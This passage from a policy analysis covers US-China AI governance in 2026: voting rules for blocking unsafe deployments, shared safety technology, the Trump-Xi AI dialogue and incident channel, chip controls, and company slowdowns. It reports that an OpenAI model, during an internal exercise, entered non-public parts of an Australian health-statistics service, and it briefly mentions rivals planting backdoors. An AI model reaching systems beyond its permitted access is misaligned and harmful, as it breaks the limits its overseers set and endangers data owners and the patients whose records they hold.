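The minority switch is a safeguard at first. With 40 members, any 12 could stop the organisation, so anyone trying to capture it would have to win over or deceive at least 29. But 12 members could also stop it to extract money or help an ally. A higher threshold would make this blackmail harder but capture easier. A reasonable compromise might let 12 members stop the machines for a week but require a majority to keep them off.

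The safeguard could also weaken as the organisation's AI improved. A switch that controls the organisation's chips would not stop a stolen copy of a model from running on other chips. Under the strategy, the organisation would also speed up the development of cyber and military defences. If these worked well, they might protect its sites from the states that were supposed to be able to attack them. Members would have to control the defences themselves, or at least keep them away from the data centres.

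A more basic dilemma is how much compute the organisation should hold, because a larger share does more to end the race but requires members to place more trust in their ability to control it. If it held 80% of frontier compute, its members could not match it even by pooling all of theirs. If it held 30%, with the United States and China holding 30% each and others the rest, any two of the three could outcompute the third. None would dominate, but the two countries would still have the means to race.

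Supporters of joint development can reply that the alternative may be worse, because a single country or company could gain the same power with fewer checks. That is a good reason to take joint development seriously if AI is about to give somebody a decisive advantage, but it is much less persuasive while the leaders are months apart and could still agree to limit their own projects. Joint development would also require the United States to hand over most of its advantage in compute, which is hard to imagine from a government whose stated aim is dominance.

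### How voting rules can stop an unsafe deployment

Voting rules matter most to a state that cannot protect itself in other ways. In a hypothetical council of 15 states, the leading state wants to deploy a new system after safety tests with unclear results. It has nine votes, including its own. A weaker member thinks the system is unsafe, and it and five allies vote against deployment.

| Rule | Result | Opponents the leader must win over |
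|---|---|---|
| A majority (8) must approve | Deployment goes ahead | None |
| Two-thirds (10) must approve | Blocked | 1 |
| All 15 must approve | Blocked | 6 |
| A majority (8) can stop it | Deployment goes ahead | None |
| At least 30% (5) can stop it | Blocked | 2 |
| A majority can stop it, but the leader has a veto | Deployment goes ahead | None |

The voting rule determines whether the six opponents can stop the system, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. The default in the absence of a decision is particularly important. The weaker member needs five allies to block a system that stays off until two-thirds approve it, but seven to stop one that can run until a majority votes against it. The last column shows how easily the leader could win over enough opponents to avoid being blocked. Under the two-thirds rule, it has to offer chips or a trade deal to just one.

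Requiring a unanimous vote protects the weaker member best, but it also lets any state block a safe system. A trailing state that gained from every delay would have reason to object each time, so the others could learn nothing about safety from its objections. The council could let any member delay a deployment for 30 days if it named a test it wanted. Five votes could extend the delay if the results were still unclear. A leading state only a few months ahead would probably insist on limiting each member to one or two such objections a year.

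Under any of these rules, the leader could lose the vote and deploy anyway, especially if it was already far ahead. The weaker member's vote constrains the leader much more if the leader automatically forfeits something by ignoring it, such as chips it has placed in escrow with a third country.

### What rivals could work on first

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if the other's weapons could not go off by mistake. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions of the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

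They ask whether a proposed cooperation on AI safety would make AI in general more capable, help the rival more, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They then compare four kinds of technical work.

| Work | Main risk | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Engineers learn about the rival's hardware, or hide a flaw that lets their country fake compliance | Use devices that do not depend on the chip's design, publish the plans and reward outsiders who find flaws |
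| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standards to favour its companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A rival uses the computers to build stronger AI, or tampers with them | Share testing software before computers, and watch how people use the system |
| Tests of what AI systems can do | Techniques that reveal a model's full abilities can also make it more useful | Begin with harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers |

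Bucknall and colleagues judge that states can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and testing. In testing, for example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A country that shared such a trick to make its tests more accurate would also show its rival how to get more from the rival's own models. By contrast, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model.

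The comparison covers the risks of each kind of work but not the benefits, and the easiest work may not be the most valuable. For instance, a common definition of an incident is safe to write but has little effect if governments hide their incidents. Verification is more promising because an agreement cannot achieve much without it, and because each country is more likely to trust equipment it helped to design.

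The Cold War provides a good precedent. The 1974 American-Soviet treaty on underground nuclear tests did not take effect until 1990, partly because the two countries disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. This Joint Verification Experiment helped them settle the dispute.

The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), based on 714 policy documents from international organisations, likewise recommends starting with practical work in particular fields instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles. A US-China commission could begin with a small laboratory in a third country. Engineers from both sides would build the network recorders and sealed computers that Cankaya describes, then spend several months trying to defeat them. They could use ordinary chips and public models, so neither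 country would expose its best systems. If the equipment withstood these attempts, the commission could try it at one commercial data centre in each country.

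## What the United States and China have agreed so far

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two countries also agreed on undefined "guardrails" and on keeping people in charge of major military action. None of these commitments limits how companies train or release models. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

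### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American government changed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier talks on climate.

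Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI again, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the American chips licensed for sale to China were not reaching buyers there.

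Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. In 2024, diplomats and security officials had been in charge. Under the new arrangement, the same officials can offer concessions on tariffs or minerals in return for concessions on AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could delay an urgent discussion of an AI risk.

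After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, each government published its own account. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is a list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI comes seventh, just before the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side:

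| Point | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

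The American and Chinese texts match closely except in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". In the American text, SI seems to mean AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to exempt its present systems could later argue that they are not superintelligent. A binding agreement would need a definition based on something inspectors can measure.

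China's list also records that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter a great deal if an AI incident looked like an attack, though it is not specifically about AI.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be much more useful than a general exchange of views. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not mention either subject.

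Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi were both strongly interested in SI and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

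These are quite different promises. Under the broader one, a missile-defence system might need a person to approve every interception, even with only seconds to decide. Under the narrower one, a general could order a campaign and let AI choose all the targets. Both go further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The idea does not come only from the American side, since Xi had said in Washington that the development of AI should always remain under human control.

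It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Their officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation at the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue.

### Testing the commitments

| Commitment | What it limits | Whether a rival can check it | What follows a breach | Why China would stay |
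|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Nothing | Yes, since each side knows whether the other attends | The talks lapse, as they did after 2024 | Information and calmer relations, at almost no cost |
| Channel for AI incidents | Silence about serious incidents, which nobody has defined | Only if it discovers the incident some other way | Nothing announced | Warning of American accidents |
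| "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing yet | No, without a definition | Nothing announced | It has nothing specific to gain or lose |
| Human involvement in major military action | Major operations that AI starts by itself | Hardly at all | Nothing announced | It is safer if the United States complies |

The commitments are easy to keep because they require little. Either country could also leave easily. China would not lose chips, money or access to American models by doing so.

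The incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War's "red telephone", is the most practical of the four. However, Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows which incidents would justify using it. Public statements also leave out who would staff it and what a government should do after receiving a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

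The missing response also affects whether a government would send a warning. Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese network by mistake. If China traces the intrusion without a warning, it has a 10% chance of retaliating, which would do the United States 30 units of harm. A warning reduces this chance to 2%, but does the United States 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. The expected harm from warning China is therefore 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6 units. The expected harm from staying silent is 3 units (0.10 × 30) multiplied by the probability that China traces the intrusion. The United States does better by warning China only if that probability is above about 53%.

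If the two governments agreed to investigate such incidents together, and this removed the risk of retaliation after a warning, the United States would lose only 1 by sending the warning. It should then send the warning if the chance of discovery is above 33%. Without an agreed response, the channel will mostly carry warnings about incidents that the other side would probably have discovered anyway. Those warnings would still be valuable in a crisis, but they would reveal little about secret projects.

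In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese text makes clear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would call for a warning.

The military understanding is almost impossible to check, because a rival can detect a missile launch but not whether a person approved it. A state could also comply in name only by having an officer approve everything a machine recommends. But the promise may need little enforcement in peacetime, since each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. A government would be tempted to break it in a fast-moving war if it believed that waiting for a person to decide would mean losing. A state that expected its rival to hand decisions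 to AI might then do the same, as in the trust dilemma.

### Chips, rare earths and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 is still the best American chip that China can buy with a licence, though Nvidia makes better ones. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

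The effect of these controls on a future agreement is mixed. As in Gan's model, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up after a breakout. But the United States cannot threaten to cut off rented computing power, one of the fastest penalties, if it has already cut it off. The restrictions may also make Chinese projects harder to observe, because the operator of a foreign data centre can see how many chips a customer is using, while only China oversees a Chinese site with Chinese chips.

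China's export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals also give it leverage, and they had already hurt the American economy when Trump went to Beijing in May. fnnews (2026) reported that the two sides reached no specific agreement there. The White House announced only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals such as yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. It used the same words about China's restrictions on equipment and technology for processing rare earths. Because the promise included no quantities or dates, the United States would find it hard to show that China had broken it. The dispute remained unresolved in November.

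Chips and minerals could be part of a bargain on AI, because each country controls something the other wants. China could offer mineral licences as part of a staged exchange of inspections for chip sales. Neither side appears to have made such an offer. American officials present the chip controls as a way to protect their country's lead, which suggests they would be reluctant to trade them away.

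Trump has also repeatedly spoken against strict rules. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and around the time of the Washington summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes officials discussing guardrails while the president rejected them in public. Even on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. He might accept a promise to test models before release if it did not slow development, but a ceiling on training would be much harder to reconcile with what he has said.

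Bessent argues more carefully that American laboratories have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also insists that competition does not affect the understanding on military AI, and he is largely right, since that promise makes both countries safer.

Bessent's argument for the lead is only partly convincing. A lead gives American defenders time to find and repair security holes before a weaker model can exploit them, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model or using it against someone who hasn't installed the repairs. If American security depends on the lead, any joint limit that lets China catch up will look like a threat. His argument therefore leaves room for warnings and shared tests but very little for shared limits.

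### The companies' calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for restraint in September came from AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would slow its development too, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

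If only American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese developers kept their old pace, the American lead of 93 days would disappear in about 186 days, or somewhat later if Chinese developers had less to copy as they came closer. So Anthropic and OpenAI can't slow down for long without either accepting that China may overtake them or getting China to slow down as well.

China would also need to know that the slowdown was real. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the slowdown did not stop its progress. METR could estimate the company's pace only with internal data, which Chinese officials cannot see. Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators could help if China trusted them. Shared measures of progress, such as pretraining loss, could also help.

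OpenAI also made a more modest request shortly before the Washington summit. It asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure around the world to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns, vulnerabilities and threats. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced a few days later could carry some of this information between the two governments, but neither could tell from it whether a company had slowed down.

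The slowdown does not bind other companies either. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are also competing to build advanced AI and could gain on Anthropic and OpenAI while those two slow down. A government rule could remove this advantage within the United States, but one is unlikely soon because Trump opposes strong regulation.

Warnings from people inside AI companies may change a government's preferences less than those people hope. In September one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at 10%. In an earlier example, a government preferred to race alone unless it put the risk of disaster above 20%. A government with those priorities could accept the researcher's estimate and still want to race.

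### Whether the talks could lead to binding limits

The more hopeful analysts value the talks for the habits they could create. The Washington summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this.

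Several Chinese experts take a similar view. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete, and finds it remarkable that they went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes another expert who considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises in responding to an AI emergency, and work on common terms. The exercises seem especially useful, because officials could learn what a warning needs to contain before they have to send a real one.

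Other analysts doubt that either government wants much more. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's approach in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* also described the channels announced in May as promising but uncertain.

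If China joined the talks to prevent new export controls, the restrictions of 16 November gave it a reason to lose interest, though it might keep talking in the hope of avoiding further ones. Its attendance is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on its own AI, and the same is true of the United States.

Experience with military talks is a better guide to the dialogue's prospects. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. It finds that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Both sides may see value in the present dialogue, but its subject, "risks and benefits", is broad, and the governments have announced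 no schedule beyond November.

Even a lasting dialogue might not produce limits. The maritime talks are a precedent for rivals managing accidents while they continue to build warships. The AI dialogue could succeed in the same way, by preventing misunderstandings while the race continues. To move towards binding limits, the two governments would have to discuss what each is willing to give up. So far they have announced only steps that require them to give up almost nothing.

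Trump and Xi's remaining business for Miami is mostly trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and deal with the trade truce that expires in January. According to BigGo Finance, they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce. Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". If the leaders return to AI, they could name the officials who will answer the incident channel and list a few kinds of incident that require a warning. Neither step would require either country to slow its AI development.
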